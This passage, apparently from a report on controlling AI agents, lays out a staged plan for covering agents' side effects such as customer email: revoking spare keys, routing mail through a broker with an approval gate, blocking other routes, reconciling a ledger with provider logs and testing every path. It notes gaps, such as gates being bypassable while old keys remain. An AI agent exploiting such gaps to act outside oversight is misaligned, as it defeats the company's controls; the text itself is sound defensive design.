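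Broad controls have to judge many kinds of actions with little information about their purpose. When none of AgentBouncer's preset rules applies, a language model decides whether the access is necessary and safe. It can extend a permission from one file to everything in a folder for the rest of the run, which avoids repeated questions but also extends any mistaken permission to the whole folder.

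Full coverage of one class takes more work for a narrower result. For customer email, the company would need to:

1. list every key and account that can send email in its name, and revoke those that only agents or forgotten scripts use
2. give the broker the only remaining key for automated mail
3. block network connections from the agents' machines to mail services
4. set up the intent, the policy and the approval gate
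5. compare the ledger with the mail provider's log every day
6. try to send a test message from an agent's machine by each route it knows about, and confirm that every attempt fails

Teams will be tempted to do the fourth step and postpone the rest, because it is the part people can see. But the gate is optional until the first three steps are done, and without the fifth, the company won't find out when somebody creates a new key. The last step is based on Jing's experience, in which only tests that actually tried to delete something exposed the worst defects.

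After this, the company can make a claim about email that an outsider can check, but not yet one about deployments, which usually have more routes and will take longer.

The two approaches complement each other. It seems best to start with the comparison in step 5, even before building a broker, because it requires no change to any agent. The providers' logs show how many effects there are, which keys cause them and which classes are largest. The sandbox and the removal of unnecessary credentials come next. Neither needs a list of operations, and the sandbox made the largest difference in Jing's tests once the simple rules were in place. The company should expect some refused work at this stage and adjust the boundaries.

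It can then cover one class fully, starting with effects it can't undo. For the company with the two example jobs, that means customer email before deployments, unless a deployment can also delete data. During this work, a short table of coverage by class, such as "customer email 100%, deployments 80%, deletions unknown", would show reviewers and auditors which conclusions they can draw from the ledger. An entry should reach 100% only after the old keys stop working.
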